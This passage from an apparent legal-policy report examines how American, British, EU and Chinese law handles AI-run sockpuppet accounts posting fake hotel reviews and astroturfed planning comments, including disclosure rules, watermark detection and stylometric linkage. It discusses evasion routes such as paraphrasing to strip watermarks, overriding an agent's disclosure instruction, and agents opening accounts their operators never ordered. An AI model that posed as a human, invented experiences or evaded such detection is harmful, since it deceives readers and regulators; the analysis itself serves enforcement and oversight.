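The FTC has also become less willing to restrict AI writing tools. In 2024, it banned the company Rytr from offering any AI service that generates reviews, but it reversed that order in December 2025. Mondaq reports that the FTC found that the original complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Businesses that post fake reviews remain liable, but the FTC now seems less likely to pursue a company merely for supplying the software.

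In Britain, Google and Amazon promised the CMA in 2025 that they would do more against fake reviews, which resolved investigations under older law. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers by October 2026 and had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April. These totals cover all kinds of consumer cases, including investigations of Ryanair and Trainline, so they can't show how strictly the CMA enforces the review ban.

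A case in Singapore involves AI more directly. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports allegations that one provider supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews, paid reviewers and a dashboard for managing ratings. In such a case, even correctly linking the accounts to one operator would lead only to the provider, and investigators would still have to find out which business had paid for each review.

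### AI labels, honest drafts and agents as customers

A review of an imaginary hotel stay is dishonest even with an AI label, because readers who see "written with AI" will still assume that somebody stayed at the hotel. According to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*, the FTC believes no disclosure can cure a false review.

A guest might tell a chatbot that the room was clean and the street noisy, then post the paragraph it writes. If the paragraph is accurate, it misrepresents nothing under either country's ban, whether or not it is labeled as AI-written. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that consumers may use AI to describe real experiences better. This may especially help people writing in a second language.

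AI can also turn accurate notes into an inaccurate review, for example by adding a friendly porter whom the guest never met. The guest wouldn't be liable in either country, but other travellers would be misinformed. A site could reduce the risk by asking reviewers to confirm that every detail comes from their own stay.

The laws are less clear about an AI agent that buys or uses a service itself. The FTC describes a consumer as "a person" who bought, used or otherwise had experience with a product, and the British definition also refers to a person's experience. Neither text deals with a reviewer that has real experience but isn't a person.

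An agent that books a room for its user learns whether the price changed at checkout and how quickly the hotel answered questions. A review that reports only these facts and identifies its author as an agent probably misleads nobody. But if the agent describes how comfortable the bed was without hearing from the guest, it is inventing an experience. With software, an agent may be the main user and could usefully report how often a service failed over 10,000 requests.

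A label is valuable in such cases because the experience is real, but without a label readers could be wrong about who had it. If the agent posted the same facts under an invented person's name and photograph, it would falsely present that person as a real reviewer.

### The twenty hotel-review accounts

In the forty-account example, none of the twenty hotel reviewers has stayed at any hotel. Each account has 60 reviews, one of which praises the operator's hotel. The American ban on writing fake reviews covers all 1,200 reviews, including the 1,180 about other hotels, because it isn't limited to reviews of the writer's own business. The maximum fine would be about $1.06 million for 20 violations and about $63.7 million for 1,200, though a court could order far less.

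Liability depends on each party's role:

| Party | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Operator acting as a business | Liable for writing or selling fake reviews | Liable for submitting them |
| Separate hotel that paid the operator | Liable if it knew or should have known | Liable for commissioning them |
| Site that only hosts the reviews | Exempt | Liable if it failed to take reasonable steps |
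| Private individual with no business purpose | Not liable | Not liable |

Labelling all twenty accounts as AI agents wouldn't change these results as long as their reviews still described stays that never happened.

The twenty planning commenters fall outside both bans because they aren't reviewing a product or service. If their comments are otherwise legal, a disclosure rule may be the only law that requires the operator to reveal that the commenters are AI agents.

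A regulator can prove that one review is fake without linking accounts. Linking them matters when the regulator wants to hold one operator responsible for all 1,200 reviews. It could also help show that a hotel should have known it was buying fake reviews, if the hotel had seen signs that the "guests" were one party.

### Purchase records and writing style

Booking records are better evidence of a stay than writing style. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are vulnerable to mechanised fraud without trustworthy purchase verification. If a site finds no booking for any of an account's 60 reviews, it has good reason to investigate.

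But a missing record doesn't prove that a review is fake. A guest's partner or employer may have made the booking, and the FTC's definition of a consumer includes people who used a product without buying it. The travel site Tripadvisor supported this approach during the consultation and welcomed the protection of anonymous reviews. Even several missing records can have an innocent explanation if the same partner always makes the booking.

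A purchase also doesn't prove that the reviewer has experience with the product. The FTC accused the review platform Sitejabber of inflating its clients' ratings with reviews collected from real customers at the point of sale, before they had received their orders.

A hotel can also book its own rooms. At $100 a night, bookings to support the 20 reviews of the operator's hotel would cost $2,000, most of which would go back to the hotel. Bookings for the other 1,180 reviews would cost $118,000, most of which would go to other hotels. Purchase verification therefore makes it expensive to attack rivals or build a convincing review history, but it is less effective at stopping a hotel from posting fake praise for itself.

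Payment and device data could expose this kind of self-booking. If twenty supposed strangers use the same bank card or phone, they are probably connected, although a family or travel agent might leave similar traces. A shared card or phone is more direct evidence of a common operator than writing style. But an operator can use separate cards and devices, and the remaining traces may then be too weak to prove anything on their own.

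Writing style could help a site decide which of these cases to examine. Suppose that only 1% of account pairs with a certain payment pattern share an operator, which gives odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a style comparison matches half of the true pairs and 2.5% of the unrelated ones. These are the rates in the earlier estimate based on Sawant's experiment, which assumed that linked accounts had the same persona file. A match would multiply the odds by

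0.5 ÷ 0.025 = 20.

The new odds are 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. That is enough to justify checking the bookings by hand, but too low to prove a link even in a civil case. The calculation assumes that payment patterns and writing style are independent evidence. If the site had selected the pairs partly because their reviews sounded alike, it would count the writing style twice.

Linking accounts by writing style can be more useful when a site has no booking records or when one operation posts reviews on several sites. Each company can normally see only its own payment and device data, but anyone can compare public reviews. A match between AI agents, however, may show only that they use the same model.

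In the United States, a business that claims to display all or most reviews of what it sells may not hide some because they are negative. It may withhold reviews that it reasonably believes are fake, provided that it applies the same criteria, such as writing style, to every review. A hotel that ran an AI detector only on its one-star reviews would fail that condition, and it might also remove honest complaints that guests had drafted with a chatbot.

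## California's bot disclosure law

California's Senate Bill 1001 was the first US law aimed directly at bots that pose as people. Governor Jerry Brown signed it in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Unlike the fake-review bans, it can apply to political comments. But it bans only a narrow kind of deception, and no prosecutor appears to have publicly brought a case under it.

### What the law forbids

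The statute, *Bots* (California Legislature, 2018), defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or "substantially all", "not the result of a person". Using a bot to communicate with someone in California is illegal if the user of the bot does all of the following:

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication;
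- aims to get people to buy or sell goods or services, or to sway how they vote in an election.

An unlabelled bot that posts earthquake alerts is therefore legal. The r/changemyview accounts would probably have been legal too, since they sold nothing and had nothing to do with an election. A person also approved each of their comments, so they might not have counted as bots. Richard Schwartz, a California lawyer, writes in *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (ABTL, 2019) that a customer-service account might similarly fall outside the definition if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges.

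Operators avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with. Schwartz expects a label in the account's name or biography to be enough. The label doesn't have to name the operator or mention the operator's other accounts, so one operator's twenty correctly labelled bots could still appear to belong to twenty different people.

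The ban applies to bots "online", which the statute defines as any public-facing website or app, so a bot on a small town's discussion forum can break the law. The law places no duty on the service providers of online platforms, which it defines as sites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. Schwartz reads this threshold as limiting the whole law to bots on large platforms, but it applies only to the exemption for service providers.

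### Who can enforce it

The statute names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The law firm Cooley, in *California Regulates Online Bots*, expected enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows public prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can also sue under that law, but only if they have lost money or property, which a misled voter usually hasn't.

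Schwartz doubts that courts would let individuals sue under the bot law itself, because nothing in its history suggests that legislators intended to allow such suits. Misled customers could sue for fraud instead, but voters would find it harder to prove that they relied on a bot's claims or suffered a loss.

Legislators evidently expected little enforcement. A committee estimated that investigations and prosecutions would cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz takes to mean less than one full-time lawyer per year. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) described the route to enforcement as unclear five years after the law took effect. When legislators considered adding penalties in 2025, neither policy committee's analysis mentioned a past case.

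The lack of cases doesn't mean that operators comply, since prosecutors may have missed violations or preferred to use broader consumer laws. The state may now be better equipped to investigate. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

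### Attempts to widen the law

Early versions of the 2018 bill were broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018) describes a version that required platforms to let users report suspected bots, to respond quickly to those reports, and to send regular reports to the Attorney General. Legislators removed these duties before passing the bill. A federal proposal, the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, died in the 2019–21 Congress, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

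In 2025, Assembly member Lori Wilson proposed a much wider duty in Assembly Bill 410. The table compares the 2018 law with the final text of AB 410, *Bots* (California Legislature, 2025).

| | 2018 law | AB 410 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the communication | A sale or an election | Any |
| Intent to mislead | Required | Not required |
| Accounts covered | Automated accounts | Accounts that a reasonable person could think are human and that post almost entirely AI-generated content |
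| Duty | None, but a clear label prevents liability | Disclose at first contact and answer truthfully if asked |
| Enforcement | Not specified | State and local prosecutors, $1,000 per violation |
| Platform exemption | Yes | Repealed |

Repealing the exemption would have required platforms to disclose only the bots they used themselves, not to search for other people's, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025). Wilson also agreed to limit the bill to bots that communicate autonomously, which would have exempted those with some human oversight. An operator might have avoided the disclosure requirement by having somebody approve each post.

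The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0. The Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) lists Microsoft among the bill's supporters. But on 29 August 2025 the California Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost, held it back. The Appropriations Committee had warned in its own *Bots* (2025) that new penalties could bring more lawsuits, at a staff cost of about $10,500 per day in court. This doesn't establish that cost was why it held the bill.

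AB 410 did not become law before the two-year legislative session closed in 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) summarises a separate law from September 2026 that still describes the 2018 ban as the existing rule on bots.

### Newer laws regulate the chatbot's provider

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, but the main new laws concern companies whose own products talk to customers.

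*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that people use for company or conversation. All twelve require the provider to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Washington's law goes furthest by requiring providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and also lets private individuals sue (National Law Review, 2026).

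California's AB 1609 applies to customer-service chatbots at businesses with annual revenue above $500 million. Businesses may not present these chatbots as human, and they must disclose that the chatbots are AI if customers could reasonably be misled. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

These laws are easier to enforce because the customer normally knows which company provides the chatbot. They are less useful against sockpuppets, which post on somebody else's platform to readers who don't know who operates them. Five of the companion-chatbot laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which might include a social-media agent. But providers owe the disclosure to the chatbot's users, and somebody who reads a comment on a planning forum isn't clearly a user of the model that wrote it.

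### The free-speech dispute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a civil-liberties group, opposed an early version of the California bill partly on this ground. It argued that a compulsory label can change a bot's message, for example when an artwork depends on the audience not knowing whether a person or a program is writing. The early bill would have covered poetry and satire as well as fraud.

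EFF also argued that enforcement would threaten anonymity. The Supreme Court protects anonymous political speech, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) points out that, although a bot label doesn't reveal anybody's name, people accused of running an illegal bot may have to reveal who they are to prove that they are human.

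Some of these accusations will probably be wrong. In an earlier letter, EFF (2018) asked how a platform could recognise a bot designed to pass as a person. Platforms might look at internet addresses, mouse movements or typing rhythm, and so mislabel people who use privacy software or who dictate their posts because of a disability. Stylometry could also mislabel people who use a chatbot to polish their own comments, because their writing may resemble that of an operator's agents.

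Defenders of the law argue that the final version is narrow. EFF itself called the removal of the provisions it opposed a "crucial victory". *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the Houston Law Review, concludes that the signed law would probably survive a constitutional challenge, though it recommends widening the commercial part so that the law doesn't appear to target political speech. *Everything Is Not Terminator* accepts that the First Amendment protects speech by bots but argues that disclosure laws aren't automatically unconstitutional.

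AB 410 needed a different defence because it covered bots with any purpose. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, courts usually review disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech. AB 410 would also have let bots discuss anything as long as they disclosed that they were bots. The analysis suggested that AI-generated speech may deserve less protection because it is less closely connected to a human speaker. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which raised this possibility for automated content moderation.

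The argument that bots have only a weak connection to a human is least convincing when an operator tells twenty agents to oppose a housing project, because the operator chose the message even though the model generates the words. The committee acknowledged that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that a disclosure duty would affect that person's rights.

Broad disclosure duties can also burden harmless civic projects. The campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that whistleblowers might one day use bots to stay anonymous. One of its members had built a bot that announced when Bay Area councils were due to discuss surveillance technology. The bot never pretended to be human, and the group cited it in arguing that a law should focus on deception.

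The objection about having to prove one is human was strongest against the early bill, which would have made platforms investigate every report. Under the final law, platforms have no such duty and the prosecutor must prove the case. An innocent person might still find it easier to give their name than to fight an accusation. Anonymous checks that a human is present, like Reddit's, only partly solve this problem because they don't show who wrote the posts.

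### What an enforcer would have to prove

Linkage could help with only part of a case under the 2018 law.

| What the enforcer must prove | What linkage could add | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The account is a bot | Little, because a person can post AI-written text by hand | Software and server logs |
| The defendant used it | A lead from one account to others | Registration, payment and device records |
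| The defendant meant to deceive people | Support, if linked accounts pose as different people | Persona files and instructions to the agents |
| The aim was a sale or a vote | Almost nothing | The posts, contracts with clients and messages |

As with fake reviews, an enforcer can prove a first violation without linking accounts. Linking helps once the enforcer knows who runs one account and wants to find that operator's others.

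Forensic scientists often express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the accounts share an operator ÷ probability of the evidence if they don't.

Multiplying the earlier odds of a common operator by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose two planning commenters have similar writing styles, and 60% of pairs of accounts with a common operator are this similar. If only 0.1% of pairs of unrelated human writers are this similar, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.001, or 600. But if 20% of pairs of accounts run by unrelated customers of the same model are this similar, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3.

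Suppose also that other evidence already makes it 20% likely that the same operator runs both accounts, or odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 600 would raise the probability to 99.3%, while a ratio of 3 would raise it to only 43%. A civil claim normally has to be proved more likely than not, so the choice of comparison group could decide the case. If both accounts use the same model, the second group is the right one, because the defendant can argue that another customer ran the other account.

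An expert also couldn't multiply the ratios for all 190 pairs among the twenty accounts as if each were separate evidence, because the pairs share accounts and a single feature of the model could make all the accounts look alike.

### Whether a court would hear the evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, how often it makes errors, what standards control its use and whether specialists generally accept it.

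A case under the bot law would more likely be heard in a California court. There, *People v. Kelly* (1976) requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted by the relevant scientists, and *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinions.

Stylometry's published error rates for human writers don't establish how often the method wrongly links AI-run accounts when different customers use the same model. An expert would need that error rate, preferably measured on customers with similar instructions and opinions. The persona experiments did not test separate operators, so a defendant would have good grounds for asking a judge to exclude a claim that the accounts share an operator.

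A judge might still allow part of the testimony. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let a forensic linguist describe similarities between texts but not give an opinion on who had written them. If AI agents wrote the texts, even a list of similarities could mislead a jury that doesn't know how many other customers' texts share them.

An investigator needs much less evidence to request records than to prove liability. California's Attorney General can issue investigative subpoenas before filing a lawsuit. Courts generally ask whether the investigation is within the agency's powers, whether the request is specific enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. A 43% chance that two accounts share an operator wouldn't prove liability, but together with other signs of automation it could help justify a request for account records. If those records show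 that both accounts used the same payment card and device, the enforcer may no longer need the stylistic evidence.

However, the subpoena itself can expose an anonymous speaker. In a private lawsuit, *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required the plaintiff to produce evidence supporting the basic elements of the claim before unmasking an online critic. A prosecutor should expect similar objections, and could limit the harm by first asking the platform whether the accounts share a device or payment method, then requesting names only if they do.

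### The twenty planning-dispute accounts

Suppose the planning dispute in the forty-account example is in a California town, and the twenty accounts post automatically as twenty local residents without a bot label. They would fit the law's definition of a bot, and their invented identities would be good evidence of an intent to mislead. Whether the law covers them would depend mainly on who decides the dispute.

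The law probably doesn't apply when a city council or planning commission decides on a project, because its members' votes aren't an election. It probably does cover comments that urge residents to vote against the project in a local referendum, or to vote out a councillor who supports it. The same unlabelled account could therefore become illegal once the project reaches the ballot.

Some cases are less clear, such as comments asking residents to sign a petition for a referendum. Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*, asked how anyone could know whether a bot was influencing an election. He worried that the uncertainty might discourage people from running legitimate political bots.

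The commercial part of the law is unlikely to cover the accounts either, because a comment in favour of planning permission doesn't ask its readers to buy anything, even though the developer may hope to sell flats if the council approves the project. AB 410 would have covered the accounts even if no referendum or sale was involved, provided that they ran without human oversight.

If the law does apply, linking the accounts affects the possible penalty. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each account as one violation, the operator could owe up to $2,500 for one account and $50,000 for twenty. If it counted every comment and each account had posted 60, the maximum for all twenty would be $3 million. Labelling the accounts as bots would remove liability under the bot law.

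The twenty hotel-review accounts have a commercial purpose, so the bot law covers them if they are unlabelled bots. An investigation of those accounts could also expose the planning commenters if both groups used the same devices. If the council was deciding the planning dispute, the investigation would then unmask the author of anonymous political speech that the bot law doesn't forbid.

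## The EU AI Act's transparency article

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The transparency duties in its Article 50 are broader than those in California's bot law because they don't depend on an intent to mislead, a sale or an election. But they cover AI systems and the text they produce, not accounts, so Article 50 doesn't require an operator to reveal that it runs several accounts.

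The article sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. The table summarises the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the amendments of July 2026.

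| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI |
| 2 | Provider | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-generated |
| 3 | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them from biometric data |
| 4 | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
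| 5 | Both | Give this information clearly, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure |

Paragraph 6 preserves other transparency laws, and paragraph 7 provides for codes of practice.

One company can be both provider and deployer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that develops an interactive system for its own use under its own name is a provider. Article 50 applies to AI systems and doesn't explicitly apply to the general-purpose models they are built on. An operator that builds its own agents around a vendor's model may therefore have the provider's duties itself. A covert operator might argue that its agents don't appear under its name, and Article 50 is too new for the courts to have settled that argument.

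### Dates, guidelines and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. An amending regulation gave them the extra time. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). All the article's duties now apply.

The guidelines, which the European Commission approved on 20 July, aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A separate code of practice from June covers paragraphs 2 and 4. Companies don't have to sign it, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

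The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A marketing agency with a turnover of €500,000 could therefore be fined at most €15,000, which may be less than a client would pay for a successful campaign.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The European Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems paragraph 1 covers. The system must be capable of a two-way exchange with people, but a single exchange is enough and the AI can start it. An agent that reads and answers replies is therefore covered, even on a platform its operator doesn't own. A program that publishes reviews but can't respond to anyone probably isn't covered, and neither is a chatbot whose text a person copies into a comment box.

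An operator is exempt from the duty only if people properly review the agent's posts, send them, and are the main participants in the conversation. Having someone available to review the posts isn't enough. This is stricter than California's AB 410 would have been.

Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. A team that repeated the r/changemyview experiment today might claim this exemption, although research-ethics standards and data-protection law would still apply.

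One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. A notice in the terms and conditions is not, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. The duty applies separately to each person who encounters the agent, so a label beside the account name on every post would be safer than a line in the profile, which many readers of a thread never open.

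Under the guidelines, agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If all the agents in the forty-account example truthfully named the same operator, any reader could link them without stylometry. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with electronic attestations held in the EU's planned digital wallets.

This duty is the closest the EU rules come to requiring an operator-level link, but its legal basis is uncertain. Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with AI, so a court might decide that the guidelines go beyond the law. The duty also concerns how the provider designs the agent. Even if a provider instructs its agent to name the person it acts for, a dishonest operator could try to override the instruction or give a false name.

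### Watermarks and short posts

Paragraph 2 requires marks on AI-generated text whatever its subject, so it covers hotel reviews as well as political comments. It exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar, but not rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Readers therefore can't tell from a mark whether a review came from a sockpuppet or from a real guest who had a chatbot turn rough notes into a review.

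An image file can carry a signed note about its origin, but text pasted into a comment box can't. The mark has to be in the choice of words, as a watermark. One common design works as follows:

1. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The model slightly favours green tokens.
3. Software with the key counts the green tokens in a text. Without a watermark, about half should be green.

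For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the test score is

z = (G − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4).

The score is the number of standard deviations between the count and the value expected by chance. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 65% and the detector's threshold is set to catch half of all marked texts.

| Length of text | Average score of marked texts | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
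| 50 tokens | 2.1 | 1.7% |
| 100 tokens | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| 200 tokens | 4.2 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 tokens | 9.5 | Practically none |

Favouring green tokens more strongly would make short texts easier to detect but would also make their wording worse. The first draft of the code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), raised this loss of quality as a problem for very short texts.

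The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) exempts very short text from watermarking. It requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but accepts that the mark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), reads this as exempting all text under 200 tokens.

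In English, 200 tokens is roughly 150 words. The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues used averaged 36 words, so a company that follows the code wouldn't have to watermark most reviews like them. Reviews in the Yelp study averaged 149 words, almost exactly the limit. The median r/changemyview comment had 226 words and would need a watermark.

The exemption makes sense for a single post but is less convincing for an account. Sixty reviews of 50 tokens each contain 3,000 tokens. If each review had a watermark like the one in the table, their combined score would average about 16, which is overwhelming evidence. But if the vendor leaves short texts unmarked, combining the reviews gives no watermark to detect.

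Even if text is watermarked, a moderator may not be able to check for the watermark. Companies that sign the code may restrict their detectors for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Platform moderators aren't among the code's examples, although the code encourages companies to make detection available within platforms. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so for now a moderator might have to query each vendor separately.

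An operator can also weaken a watermark by paraphrasing the text with another model. Bontcheva and colleagues require companies to test their marks against paraphrasing and repeated translation, but only as far as current technology allows. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may itself be the provider responsible for adding the watermark, and a dishonest operator won't add one.

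A detected watermark is better evidence than style of which vendor's model wrote a text. The language models that attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude were misled by a similarity in style, whereas a watermark depends on a secret key that another lab's model wouldn't normally have. But if a vendor uses one key for all its customers, a match shows at most that two accounts use the same model, not that the same customer runs them.

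A vendor could in principle hide a customer number in the watermark of a long text. The European Commission says providers shouldn't process information about the creator for marking, because marking concerns how a text was made, not who made it. This protects ordinary users from having their identity embedded in everything they write with AI, but it also rules out marks that could link sockpuppet accounts.

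### AI-written text on matters of public interest

Paragraph 4 requires a visible label on AI-written text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets this to include opinions as well as facts, and local matters as well as national ones. One of its examples is an AI-written summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The requirement therefore seems to cover comments on a local planning dispute, unless they are too short to communicate anything of substance, but probably not ordinary hotel reviews.

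The deployer doesn't have to label the text if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, including its facts, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. The r/changemyview researchers said they checked comments for harmful content, but that check alone wouldn't have met this standard.

Under the guidance, whoever takes editorial responsibility should also publish their identity and contact details where readers can easily find them. A covert operator can't do this and remain hidden, because naming itself as the editor of all twenty planning accounts would let readers see the connection.

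It would be harder to establish whether the review took place. According to Freshfields, the code requires deployers to document their review process but not each review. An operator with a named editor could therefore publish thousands of comments and claim that someone had read them all. An authority could still test the claim by comparing the number of comments with the number of staff available.

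The duty has two other gaps:

- **Private individuals.** A resident who uses AI to argue about a planning application in a purely personal capacity isn't a deployer. This protects people who need help with writing, but it might also protect an individual who runs twenty accounts as a hobby. If that person built the agents, the provider's duties could still apply.
- **Clients.** A company that hires an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer either. A property developer who pays for "local support" and asks no questions might owe nothing under Article 50, whereas under Britain's fake-review ban a hotel that commissions fake reviews is liable.

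### What platforms must do

A platform that only hosts other people's AI-written posts isn't a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require them to look for unlabelled accounts.

The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess risks to elections and public debate, including risks from inauthentic or automated use of their service, and then take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A very large platform therefore can't ignore networks of AI sockpuppets, but it can choose how to deal with them.

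The Act lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video as one measure, but doesn't mention text there. The Act also prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything their users post.

When a platform of any size suspends an account for breaking its rules, it must normally tell the user why and whether it used automated tools to decide. If the reason given were that the user's writing resembles another account's, an innocent user would find it hard to contest without knowing how often the method makes mistakes. All but the smallest platforms must also let users appeal, and can't leave the appeal entirely to software.

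### Data-protection limits on stylometry

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including people who use pseudonyms. A platform that profiles everyone's writing to find AI accounts doesn't know in advance which accounts belong to people, so it has to treat all the profiles as personal data.

The most likely legal basis for the profiling is the platform's legitimate interest in preventing fraud and manipulation. The platform must show that the profiling is necessary for this purpose and that its users' rights don't outweigh that interest. If a search of all 100,000 accounts in the forty-account example produced about 500,000 false links for 702 true ones, it would be hard to justify profiling everyone who writes their own posts, especially since similar tools can expose the people behind pseudonyms.

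A search of 200 accounts that already share suspicious sign-up data is much easier to defend, because it affects fewer people and most of the links it finds could be real. The platform should collect no more data than it needs, delete the profiles when the investigation ends, and not reuse them for purposes such as advertising. Large-scale profiling is likely to require a formal risk assessment beforehand.

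The GDPR sets stricter rules for biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so a profile that recognises one person's writing might qualify. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices treat typing rhythm as biometric data and exclude the written text itself. If a court classified writing profiles as biometric, a platform would normally need each user's explicit consent or a specific legal exception, and sockpuppet operators would be unlikely to consent.

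Political opinions also receive special protection. People who comment on a planning dispute have made their opinions public, which may allow a platform to process the comments. It is less clear that they have made public a style profile linking those comments to a second account, where they might discuss an illness.

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing an account that someone relies on for income could be such an effect. A platform can reduce the risk of breaching this rule by using a stylistic match only to decide which cases a trained person should investigate.

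### The forty accounts under EU law

Suppose the operator in the forty-account example is a marketing agency in the EU that built its own agents. If it counts as their provider, it would have the following duties.

| Duty | Twenty hotel reviewers | Twenty planning commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the account is AI | Only if the agents can respond to people | Yes, if they can respond to other commenters |
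| Watermark the text | Yes, except in very short reviews | Yes, except in very short comments |
| Label public-interest text | Probably not | Yes, unless a named editor is responsible and someone has reviewed it |
| Disclose the common operator | Not in Article 50, but the guidelines expect interactive agents to name whom they act for | Same |

The article covers the planning commenters much better than California's law, which would apply only if the dispute reached the ballot. For the hotel reviewers, EU consumer law separately bans traders from submitting or commissioning fake reviews.

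As under California's law, an authority can prove a first violation without linking accounts. Linkage matters more for the size of the fine, which depends partly on how serious the violation was and whether it was intentional. Twenty accounts that pose as unrelated residents suggest a deliberate plan, but to use them as evidence of intent, the authority needs to show that the agency ran them all. Evidence that they share a model is not enough.

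With 100,000 accounts, the platform is far below the threshold for the Digital Services Act's rules on very large platforms. Article 50 does not require it to search for the forty accounts, and data-protection law discourages it from profiling everyone to find them.

### China's labelling rules

China gives platforms a much more active role. Its *Measures for the Labelling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels to certain content and hidden labels to file metadata. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check what users upload and add one of three labels:

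- "AI-generated" if the metadata identifies the content as such;
- "possibly AI-generated" if there is no such metadata but the user declares it;
- "suspected AI-generated" if there is neither, but the platform detects other signs of AI.

The third label lets a platform act on evidence too weak to justify a suspension. It also exposes honest writers to public accusation when the detector is wrong. This risk is greatest for short comments, which have no file metadata and give a detector little text to examine.

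The Chinese labels describe content and don't connect accounts, but the authorities can connect them in other ways. Chinese platforms must verify users' real identities, and an AI service that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must keep records of that user for at least six months. These records can identify an operator more directly than writing style can, but the identity checks apply to everyone who wants to post, not only to people who run AI agents.

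## Tracing an agent to its operator through the model vendor

Model vendors' customer records could link accounts to their operator, which writing style can't do. The difficulty is matching a platform account to a vendor's customer. Such matching matters even when the operator is honest, because an agent can open accounts its operator doesn't know about.

### Accounts that the operator didn't order

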